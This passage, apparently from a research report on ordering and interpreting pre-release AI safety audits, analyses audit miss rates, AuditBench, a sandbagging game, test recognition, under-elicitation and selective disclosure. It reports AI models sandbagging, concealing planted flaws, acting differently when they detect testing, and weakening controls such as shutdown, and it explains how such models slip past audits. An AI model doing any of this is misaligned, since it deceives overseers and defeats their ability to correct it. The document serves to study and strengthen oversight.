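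| Sandbagging game, without training | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Sandbagging game, with training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

### How well anyone knows the rates

Taylor and colleagues say their sample is too small to estimate error rates. A useful estimate would require many more models. In the running case, with a false alarm rate of 10%, testing was worthwhile only if the miss rate was below about 8%. To be 95% confident that the miss rate was that low, auditors would have to test 36 hazardous models without missing one.

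AuditBench has enough models, but its success rates depend on how the researchers trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The groups differed only in their training, and Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group a future model with a real hidden flaw would resemble. They also think planted habits may be easier to find than unintended ones.

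A test model may not have the habit it was trained to show. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 smaller AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its habit in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed, so an auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six may be right. This probably matters less for the 56 larger models, which all showed their habits more strongly than the original Llama did.

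Underestimating the miss rate can lead to a large loss. In the running case with 10% false alarms, a developer who believes that both audits miss 5% of hazards expects a total loss of 0.38 and releases any model that passes both. If the true miss rate is 20%, the expected loss is 0.92, almost twice the loss from holding every model untested.

### Misses and false alarms

ECED's guarantee requires each audit to have equal miss and false-alarm rates. There is no reason to expect this of a real audit, and the sandbagging game suggests how far apart the two rates might be. The game also shows why a developer needs to know both rates to interpret a pass. If an audit misses half of all hazardous models and never raises a false alarm, a pass lowers the probability of a hazard from 0.3 to 0.18. If an audit with the same miss rate flags two thirds of safe models, as the auditors in the second phase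 did, a pass raises the probability to 0.39. Five models are too few to show that a pass from those auditors really is evidence of a hazard.

With sandbagging, a developer can avoid the problem by removing the flaw instead of detecting it. Taylor and colleagues found that training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance on that test. This was an unreliable way to detect sandbagging because honest models sometimes improved too. But a developer who only wants to know what a model can do can train it this way and use the higher score, whether or not the model was sandbagging. The method may work less well on models that underperform because of goals they acquired on their own.

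Many audits also depend on a language model to grade the results. UK AISI calibrates its automatic graders with scores from human experts, but still advises against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, partly because of grading errors. The developer needs separate rates of agreement with human judges for dangerous and harmless transcripts, because a high overall rate can hide missed dangers. For example, if 5% of transcripts show dangerous behaviour, a grader that never flags anything agrees with a perfect human judge 95% of the time but misses every dangerous transcript.

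### Repeating an audit or changing it

Some errors vary from run to run. When UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company network, the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, a test with one attempt misses the capability 70% of the time, and a test with ten attempts misses it about 3% of the time. Expert red teamers usually try each scenario once, so they can miss capabilities in this way.

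Ten attempts still leave the success rate uncertain, since three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports a higher score for a newer version of the same model. If the two versions were equally capable, the newer one would still lead by at least that much about 18% of the time by chance.

Other errors recur when an audit is repeated. Using only chat, the AuditBench agent found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found a planted habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. That difference is too large to be chance, so the agent must be consistently worse at finding some habits. Repeating the same audit would therefore help less than the average miss rate suggests.

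Changing the tool can help more. On one model that was biased against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 15 of 16 with either of two other tools. When the agent could read transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program, it found the deferential habit in 41 of 64 runs, but the concern for animal welfare in only 37. Chat and Petri have different weaknesses, so a developer who can run two audits would probably learn more from one of each than from two of the same kind.

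Audits that use different tools can still share a source of error. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points and nine of the twelve did worse, so whatever made those models hard to audit affected nearly every tool.

### Tests that understate a model

An audit can also miss a hazard because the testers don't get the model's best work, a problem called under-elicitation. One cause is stopping too early. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a well-defended simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December 2026, UK AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models had succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never had.

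Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that successful runs took a median of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. If AISI had stopped every run after a day, GPT-6 Astra would have failed more than half the time and might have looked much less dangerous. AISI treats even these results as a minimum, since better tools, larger budgets or a human guiding the model could improve them.

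Tests of a model's behaviour can understate a hazard too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 16 scenarios in which a model has a task to do and could weaken a control over itself, though the task does not require it. Several comparison models scored zero on one scenario, meaning they never weakened the control. In the transcripts the researchers reviewed, these models had not noticed that a shutdown would interrupt their work, so they never considered doing so. Their scores are therefore little evidence of whether they would show restraint if they noticed.

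Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is if testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they later use to score it. For this reason, UK AISI uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

### Models that recognize tests

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently than it would in real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell the difference by asking each to classify records of 413 test sessions and 333 real ones. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test session as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three large American developers scored higher than that developer's older ones.

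The measurement also has errors. Asking every model the same questions, instead of choosing the best questions for each, lowered some scores by up to 0.08. Differences between the models that wrote the responses accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like the real sessions seemed.

A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, so researchers also count how often models mention being tested unprompted. The counts vary widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so about 13% of the time in the tests covered by Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), the rate stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. The rate also depends on whether the auditor sees a model's raw reasoning or a summary. *Value Leakage* (2026) found clear awareness in 5.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's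 raw reasoning but in only 2.6% of the summaries. All of these counts may be too low, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

Test recognition matters to a release decision if it changes the result, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity that seemed to represent tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more in some cases. It was still at least as well behaved as earlier Claude models, so recognition accounted for only part of its improvement. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites work by Nayan and colleagues showing that the ability to recognize a test and the tendency to act on it vary independently.

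*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. A developer would need to know how often a hazardous model passes an audit because it recognizes the test, but nobody has yet measured this.

### Faulty test setups

A mistake in building a test can make a model look more or less capable than it is. In Zero Energy, one of UK AISI's cyber tests, a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though no login credentials. The result therefore shows what the models can do once they have a foothold in a network, and it could be a false alarm about their ability to break in from outside. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*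 that the institute plans to test both starting positions. In another of the institute's cyber tests, setup errors in some runs may have made the task harder, SecurityBrief UK reports.

A single error can also affect several audits that look independent if they share a contractor, a grader or a set of prompts. Tech Trenches' *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies* reports that a fault in one contractor's test environment affected evaluations for several competing developers in 2026. The contractor's chief executive blamed a configuration mistake, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

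### Flaws that nobody listed

The running case has four hypotheses, one of which is true. The AuditBench agent had no such list, and part of its difficulty was thinking of the right hypothesis. For example, summaries of one model's conversations directly described its habit of becoming more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the agent mistook this for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easier than coming up with it.

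The scenarios that come with Petri have a similar limit. Many of them give the model an opportunity for serious sabotage, and they aren't meant to cover every kind of unwelcome behaviour. In half of the runs where the agent read Petri's summaries, it used its own questions to test for behaviours that the summaries listed as suspected, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised when chat was its only tool.

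The theorems have no term for this kind of error. A developer can add a hypothesis such as "some other hazard" and give it a probability, but then has to guess what each audit would find if that hypothesis were true. If no audit would detect the other hazard, its probability can only rise as the model passes more audits. A developer who starts with a probability above 0.1 for this hypothesis could then never release a model.

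### When audits share a cause of error

Test recognition, under-elicitation and a faulty grader can each make a hazardous model pass many audits at once. In a simple version of the running case, suppose that 20% of models with hazard A pass every behavioural audit for it (one that judges a model by what it does in tests). Suppose also that the same is true of hazard B, separately, and that the audits otherwise make no errors. The full review is also behavioural, so it has the same weakness.

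A model without hazard A always passes, and a model with it passes with probability 0.2. After any number of passes,

P(A | all passed) = 0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) = 0.06 / 0.76 = 0.079.

The number of audits doesn't appear in the formula, because a model that passes one behavioural audit for A will pass them all. The same holds for B, so the probability of at least one hazard is 1 − 0.921² = 0.152. This is above the threshold of 0.1, so the developer should hold every model without running these audits.

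A developer who assumes that the misses are independent will reach a very different conclusion.

| Audits passed for each hazard | P(hazard) if misses are independent | P(hazard) with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.152 | 0.152 |
| 2 | 0.033 | 0.152 |
| 3 | 0.007 | 0.152 |
| 10 | less than 0.0000001 | 0.152 |

The estimates agree after one audit for each hazard, so the error appears only when the developer adds more audits. If a single cause hid both hazards, as a model's ability to recognize tests might, the floor would be slightly higher, at 0.172, because a model with both hazards would be as likely to pass as a model with one.

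The 20% figure is invented, and a lower one could change the decision. If the shared cause hid fewer than about 12.6% of hazards, passing both audits would permit release. The audits would be worth running only if it hid fewer than about 9.5%.

Above that level, the developer needs an audit that errs for a different reason, but it doesn't have to be very good. Suppose a new audit for each hazard misses half of all hazardous models, but its misses are unrelated to the shared cause and it raises no false alarms. If the model also passes both new audits, the probability of a hazard falls to 0.081, which is low enough for release, whereas a hundred more behavioural audits would have left it at 0.152.

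Permission to release is not enough to make the new audits worthwhile, because they miss half of the hazardous models. If they missed only 20% and the developer ran them last, they would be worth buying at up to about 0.19 each, almost twice the price of the alignment audit.

Plausible candidates for an audit whose errors are separate from those of existing audits include training a model before measuring its capabilities and examining its internal activity. In the sandbagging game, a method that examined internal activity correctly flagged deception in one of the sandbaggers, but it also raised false alarms, and the auditors didn't trust it enough to rely on it. Developers can use planted flaws to test whether a new audit's errors really are separate, by measuring its miss rate among the hazardous models that the old audits pass. If that rate is close to 100%, the new audit adds almost nothing,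 however accurate it is on other models.

### Adding the cause to the hypotheses

The developer can represent a shared cause by adding it to each hypothesis as a variable that no audit observes directly. Each hazard then has three possible states instead of two: absent (probability 0.7), present and visible to behavioural audits (0.24), or present but hidden from them (0.06). Two hazards give nine hypotheses instead of four.

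Including in the hypothesis whether each hazard is hidden restores independence, because the hypothesis then determines the result of every behavioural audit in the example. If the audits also made occasional errors of their own, those errors would be independent given the longer hypothesis, as ECED requires.

But the developer may now be unable to tell release cases from hold cases. A model would pass every behavioural audit under both "neither hazard" and "A hidden, B absent", yet the right decision differs between the two. No behavioural audit can cut the edge between them, so EC² can never finish, and its bound doesn't apply because no other policy can finish either. ECED's bound similarly fails because no policy can bring the chance of a wrong decision close to zero.

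Sorting outcome vectors instead of hypotheses avoids this. If only behavioural audits are available, even the vector in which every audit passes falls into the hold class, so EC² stops immediately, as it did when two independent audits each missed 20% of hazards. Holding is the right decision, but the developer learns nothing about the model.

If the menu also includes an audit for each hazard that detects it without error even when it is hidden, the audits can cut all the edges and the guarantee applies again. The least likely hypothesis is now that both hazards are present and hidden. Its probability is 0.06² = 0.0036, down from the previous minimum of 0.09, so the repaired factor for EC² rises from 23 to 49.

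That factor stays at 49 however many behavioural audits the developer adds, because they all give the same result on any given hazard. If each audit missed 20% of hazards independently, ten audits for each hazard would raise the factor to about 281. The guarantee relative to the best policy is therefore stronger when the errors share a cause, even though the developer would learn far more from audits with independent errors.

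Including the cause in the model also lets the developer calculate how much a test for it is worth. Suppose one cause, present in 20% of all models whether or not they are hazardous, hides both hazards, and a perfect check can detect it. Like the wiring test, the check provides no information about the hazards on its own, so its value is zero under both the myopic rule and information gain. But if the developer runs it on models that have passed the capability and alignment audits, it shows which of those passes are reliable. The check would be worth running at any price below about 0.45, three times the combined price of the two audits.

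Developers cannot use any existing measure of evaluation awareness to identify which models passed an audit despite being unsafe. A model may recognize a test and behave no differently, so a developer who withheld every model that could recognize tests would withhold many safe ones. This approach would also not detect unsafe models that passed for some other reason, such as a time limit that was too short.

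## Carrying out the sequence

Developers soon meet conditions that these rules leave out. Time is often scarcer than money, and developers usually repair and retest a model that fails an audit. The probabilities in the rules are guesses, and the company running the audits usually wants to launch.

### Running audits at the same time

In the running example, doing both audits at once costs 0.15, while doing them in sequence costs 0.12 on average. Doing them at once is therefore worthwhile only if the time saved is worth more than 0.03, which is $3 million if holding back a safe model costs $100 million.

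Suppose each audit takes a week, so parallel testing releases safe models a week earlier. Delay does harm only if the model is safe, and 49% of models are. Parallel testing is therefore worth its extra cost of 0.03 only if a week's delay to a safe model loses more than 0.03 / 0.49 = 0.061, or about $6 million. If the launch date leaves only one week for testing, the alternative is to hold the model untested and lose 0.49, so parallel testing is clearly better.

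With more audits, the developer can run them in groups. Suppose release requires four passes, the audits cost the same, and a model fails each independently with probability 0.3. Running them one at a time takes 2.53 audits on average, and running them together takes 4. Running two, then the other two only if the model passes both, takes an average of 2 + 0.49 × 2 = 2.98. This achieves about 70% of the reduction from running them one at a time.

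Choosing a group of audits by their individual scores can select redundant audits. If the menu included a second, identical capability audit, EC² would score both copies at 3.56 and the alignment audit at 1.78, so the top two would both test for hazard A. The developer should instead score each candidate by what it adds to the group. Once the group includes the capability audit, a copy adds no edge weight, while the alignment audit adds 0.2499 − 0.1779 = 0.072.

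In *Scalable Batch-Mode Deep Bayesian Active Learning via Equivalence Class Annealing*, Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2021) build groups this way to choose which examples people should label for training a neural network. Their score is adapted from ECED. Finding the best group is NP-hard for most scores. Scoring a large group exactly is also slow, so they estimate the score from random samples.

### How much a few rounds lose

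With some menus of audits, the developer needs to pause at least once to read results before choosing the next audit. Suppose a triage audit shows which of 32 areas contains a model's weakness, and each area has a specialist audit that settles the release decision. In two rounds, the developer can run the triage audit and then the one specialist audit it needs, but in a single round it has to book all 32 specialist audits.

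Agarwal, Assadi and Khanna (2018), in *Stochastic Submodular Cover with Limited Adaptivity*, showed how quickly this kind of loss shrinks as rounds are added. If results are independent and testing must make Q whole units of progress in total, a plan with r rounds can keep its cost within about Q^(1/r) times that of the best fully adaptive policy, apart from logarithmic factors. On some menus, no plan with r rounds can do much better. Ghuge, Gupta and Nagarajan (2021), in *The Power of Adaptivity for Stochastic Submodular Cover*, proved a similar result for audits whose outcomes depend on each other, with the number of possible outcome vectors in place of Q. With 1,024 outcome vectors, the main factor is 1,024 for one round, 32 for two, about 10 for three and 4 for five.

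These figures are worst cases. With 30 equally priced audits, overspending cannot exceed a factor of 30, so the one-round figure is uninformative. For k-of-n gates, the one-round factor is at most two.

In both papers, a round is a fixed order of audits that the developer runs one at a time, stopping when it has seen enough. This suits a developer who must book testers ahead but can cancel them. In the running case, fixing the order loses nothing, but it doesn't save calendar time. Agarwal and colleagues note that if the audits in a round run at the same time, a developer who insists on certainty must generally include every remaining audit in the last round. Both papers therefore allow a small chance of ending without an answer, in which case the obvious fallback is to hold the release.

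In experiments by Ghuge and colleagues with up to 10,000 outcome vectors, about six rounds did as well as full adaptivity, and most of the improvement came in the first few rounds. Six rounds of week-long audits would take longer than any testing window in the table of disclosed periods, and most developers have time for only one or two rounds.

### When a fix changes the model

The running example ends when an audit finds a hazard. In practice, the developer will often retrain the model or add a filter, and any audit passed earlier is then evidence about the previous version.

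Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, warn that further training can remove a model's safety behaviour even when the new data contain nothing harmful. They also found that trivial changes to the training set-up caused surprisingly large shifts in the safety scores. According to the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), an update meant for one task may change what a model refuses on other tasks, and merging components that passed separately may invalidate the assumptions behind each pass.

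A model's safety can change even if its weights don't. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) treats switching between a model's thinking and non-thinking modes as a possible change in safety, and measures it separately. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends testing the complete system that users will get, including its memory, tool permissions and workflows.

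Some repairs seem to make a model safer without making it less useful. In *Safety at One Shot* (2026), training on a single safety example cut the success rate of harmful requests to zero in two models that earlier training had made unsafe. The models did no worse at writing database queries or on two general benchmarks. These tests measure usefulness, so they can't show whether the repair introduced a different hazard.

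Repeating every audit after every fix is safe but expensive. To decide which ones to repeat, write s for the probability that the fix introduced a hazard the model had previously been cleared of. If s is below the release threshold and everything else is clean, releasing without a repeat loses s × L_release on average. An error-free repeat prevents that loss and costs c, so the developer should repeat the audit if

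s > c / L_release.

In the running case, this means repeating the capability audit if the chance of a new problem is above 0.05 / 9, or about 0.6%, and the alignment audit if it is above 1.1%. Fixing a typo in a usage policy might carry less risk than that, but few developers could honestly claim that retraining a model does.

If the repeat has a miss rate m and a false-alarm rate f, it prevents less harm and sometimes blocks a safe model. The condition becomes

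s × (1 − m) × L_release > c + (1 − s) × f × L_hold.

With 20% misses and 10% false alarms, the limit for the capability audit rises to about 2%.

The developer must repeat the audit that failed, but a pass is weaker evidence after a fix, because the fix may have taught the model to pass the audit without removing the hazard. Suppose a fix removes the hazard half the time, hides it from the audit one time in ten, and otherwise does nothing. Among repaired models that pass, the probability of the hazard is 0.1 / 0.6 = 0.17, which is too high for release. A fix has to be more than nine times as likely to remove the hazard as to hide it for a pass to justify release. For the same reason, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* says that developers should not judge an updated model by the scores they used to select it. A developer should keep one version of each audit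 away from the people making repairs.

The case for parallel testing is also stronger when the developer expects to fix the problems that audits find. Suppose every fix works and introduces no new problems, and after each one the developer reruns every audit the model had already passed. Testing in sequence then costs 0.21 on average. Running both audits at once, fixing whatever they find and running both again costs 0.227. The extra cost of parallel testing falls from 0.03 to 0.017, because a model that fails the capability audit now still needs the alignment audit after it is fixed.

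The EU's Code of Practice takes a similar approach to updates. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says developers must complete the whole risk-management process before a release and again before a significant update. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes lighter tests at trigger points between these full rounds. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can skip a new outside evaluation by showing that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complied. Comparable benchmark scores are one of the criteria for similarity, but a repair can leave the scores unchanged while altering something they don't measure.

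### Checking the guesses

The probability of 0.3 for each hazard is an estimate, so the developer can vary one figure at a time to see how much it must change before the plan changes.

| Figure | Value used | Alignment audit should come first if it is | Hold without testing if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of hazard A | 0.3 | below 0.15 | above 0.92 |
| Probability of hazard B | 0.3 | above 0.6 | above 0.85 |
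| Loss from holding a safe model | 1 | no change | below 0.24 |
| Price of every audit | as listed | no change | more than 4.1 times as high |

The plan still holds if any of these guesses is far off. It is much more sensitive to them once audits can err, because the effect of each guess then depends on the others. With 10% false alarms, the 8% limit on the miss rate rises to 15% if each hazard has a probability of 0.2, and falls to 5% if the probability is 0.4. Two people who agree that the audits miss 10% of hazards can therefore disagree about whether to run them, if one puts the probability at 0.2 and the other at 0.4. A better estimate of the miss rate might settle the disagreement, but more arguing about the price of the audits won't.

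If the same audit comes first across the plausible range of estimates, the developer can start it while refining those estimates. If the final decision changes within that range, the developer should refine the estimate that changes it before paying for more of the same tests.

### Learning the error rates

A developer can also update the error rates as evidence arrives. The usual tool is the Beta distribution, which acts as a running count. Starting with every miss rate equally likely, suppose auditors catch x planted flaws and miss y. The average estimate of the miss rate is then

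(y + 1) / (x + y + 2).

Ten catches and no misses give an average miss rate of 8.3%, and an eleventh catch lowers it to 7.7%, just low enough for testing to be worthwhile in the running case. This takes fewer planted flaws than the 36 needed for 95% confidence because, when each audit runs once, the expected loss depends only on the average miss rate. If an audit runs twice, uncertainty about that rate also matters. After eleven catches, a hazardous model is nearly twice as likely to pass both runs as the square of 7.7% suggests, because passing the first is a sign that the audit is weaker than the developer thought.

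*Efficient Online Learning for Optimizing Value of Information* combines this counting with EC² for a telephone help desk. Before each call, the system draws a set of rates at random from its current distributions and plans the questions as if those rates were true. After the call, it receives the real fault and updates its counts. The random draws lead it to try questions with little data. In 100,000 simulated calls, this method needed fewer questions than always planning with the best current estimate. The paper also proves a bound on the total shortfall that grows roughly with the square root of the number of calls. The average shortfall per call therefore shrinks, except for the part caused by leaving out unlikely hypotheses, though the constant in the bound can be enormous.

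The method depends on learning after each decision whether it was correct. A developer that holds a model back never finds out whether it was safe, and a fault in a released model can go unnoticed for months. The practical substitute is to use models with planted flaws, where the developer already knows the answer. These models are also the right place to experiment, because experimenting on real decisions could lead to the release of a hazardous model if the method happens to draw low miss rates.

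### Stopping early and hiding results

So far the developer has wanted the right answer. Suppose instead that it wants to launch, and that a regulator makes the final decision. Suppose also that the developer has ruled out hazard B, and that the capability audit has 20% misses and 10% false alarms, with fresh errors on each run. The model fails once and then passes, and the developer stops there. The probability of hazard A is

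0.3 × 0.8 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.43.

The same results give the regulator the same probability of a hazard whether the developer planned two runs or planned to continue until it got a pass. The hazard affects when the developer stops only through results that the regulator can see, so the plan cancels out of Bayes' rule. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) gives the general result.

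Lowering the probability of hazard A from 0.3 to the threshold of 0.1 requires evidence that favours safety by a factor of 3.86. If the regulator sees every run and has the error rates right, at most 1 / 3.86, or 26%, of hazardous models will ever reach that threshold, however long testing continues.

Hidden runs remove this protection. Suppose the developer keeps testing until the model passes and then reports only the pass.

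| Runs the developer can make | Hazardous models that get a pass | Probability of hazard A after a reported pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.09 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 67% | 0.22 |
| 10 | 89% | 0.28 |

A regulator who takes the pass at face value will use 0.09 in every row and approve the release.

Something similar happened on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users vote between anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would be about two standard deviations too high. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the ranking, and the ranking measures popularity, not safety, but the same arithmetic would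 apply to an audit.

People don't fully correct for the selection of evidence they are shown. In a laboratory experiment, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2024) found in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* that some receivers partly ignored that senders had chosen what to show them.

A regulator that sees everything still has reasons to care about stopping rules. Gandenberger (2017), in *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions*, imagines a drug company that tests until the results look good. The regulator's beliefs should depend only on the data, but its policy affects which trials companies run next. The regulator may therefore do better to announce a stricter standard for trials designed to stop when the results look good. An odd stopping rule can also suggest that the company has undisclosed data.

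*Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) raises a different objection. It shows by simulation that stopping early can make the stated odds misleading when the prior is a convenient default and not a real belief. Many priors in a release decision will be defaults like this, which is another reason to vary them.

### Who should choose

Requiring developers to publish every result may discourage them from testing. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) models a company whose safety standard is lower than the regulator's. If the regulator already leans towards keeping a product on the market, the company may avoid a public test, because a mildly bad result could lead to a withdrawal that the company doesn't want. It would run the test in private, and would disclose a result bad enough that it also wanted to withdraw the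 product. Private testing leaves both sides better off when their standards are far apart, but the regulator does better with public testing when the standards are close.

This objection to forced disclosure is serious for models already on the market, but much weaker before release if the regulator starts out against approval, as in the running case. The company then has nothing to lose from another test, and in Herresthal's model it keeps testing until the deadline.

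Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, ask who should control the standard when the company pays for the research. They compare three arrangements:

- The company decides when to stop and makes a single request, which the regulator approves if approval is better than rejection on the evidence so far.
- The regulator can keep asking for more evidence.
- The regulator commits to a standard before research begins.

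If research cost nothing and delay did no harm, it would be best for the regulator to commit in advance, because leaving the choice to the company would let through too many bad products. But a regulator that doesn't pay for research asks for too much of it, and companies then abandon products that might have proved good. When research is expensive enough, or delay harmful enough, leaving the choice to the company gives the highest combined benefit. Whatever the cost, both sides do better when the regulator commits in advance than when it is free to ask for more.

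In the running case, an extra review requirement can deter a developer from testing at all. Suppose the developer gains v from a release and pays for the audits. It expects to pay 0.12 for a 49% chance of release, so it will start testing if v is above 0.24. If the regulator also demands a full review after two clean audits, the expected cost rises to 0.34, and v has to be above 0.69. Some safe models would then never reach the regulator, even though it would learn nothing new from the review.

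This gives the developer a good argument against open-ended demands for evidence. But Henry and Ottaviani assume that all results are public, that the regulator's losses include all the harm, and that the company has no rivals.

The regulator's case rests largely on the last point. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two developers who compete to launch first, and both release earlier than would be best for society. A minimum safety standard can correct this, but a compulsory waiting period makes it worse, because developers announce earlier to start the period and then can't improve the model until it ends. The paper is a preliminary draft, and the waiting-period result depends on that restriction. The paper also assumes that more development always makes a model safer, which rules out a hazard like A that may grow with capability. Still, the result is a reason to specify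 what an audit has to show, not just how many days it should last.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about restraint without a regulator. In their model, a disaster would end both firms' profits, and the risk rises as the leading firm's capabilities get further ahead of safety research. Self-interested firms slow down when the risk is high and race when it is low, and in between either can happen. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal capabilities for a while, since one can build a lead before its rival reacts. The firms count only their own lost profits, so a risk too low to slow them down may still be far too high for everyone else. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that the developer in second place needs the most watching.

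The order of the audits is probably the least important thing for a regulator to control. The developer knows more about what each test costs, and an order chosen to suit the developer can't bias the regulator's conclusion if the regulator sees every result. The regulator should fix the release threshold and the reporting rules before testing starts. Whether it also needs a list of compulsory audits depends on the prior probability of each hazard. In the running case, one clean audit is not enough for release, so a developer gains nothing by stopping early. If each hazard instead had a prior probability of 0.03, the regulator would approve an untested model, and a developer eager to launch would have no reason to test it.

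### Failures and what to do about them

| Failure | How it shows itself | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Audits run together duplicate each other | one result almost always predicts the next | score each audit by what it adds to the group |
| A fix breaks something that had passed | scores move on tests unrelated to the fix | repeat every audit for which s > c / L_release |
| A fix hides a hazard | the model passes the old test and fails a new version | keep one version away from the people making repairs |
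| The prior is wrong | the decision changes within the plausible range | get better evidence on that figure before buying more audits |
| The miss rate is wrong | auditors miss more planted flaws than expected | update the rate and recalculate the whole plan |
| The developer leaves out bad results | computing logs show more runs than the report | register runs in advance and count missing ones as failures |
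| The regulator keeps asking for more | developers abandon promising models partway through | commit to a standard before testing starts |
| Rivals rush each other | testing periods shrink after a competitor's launch | set a minimum standard that applies to all of them |
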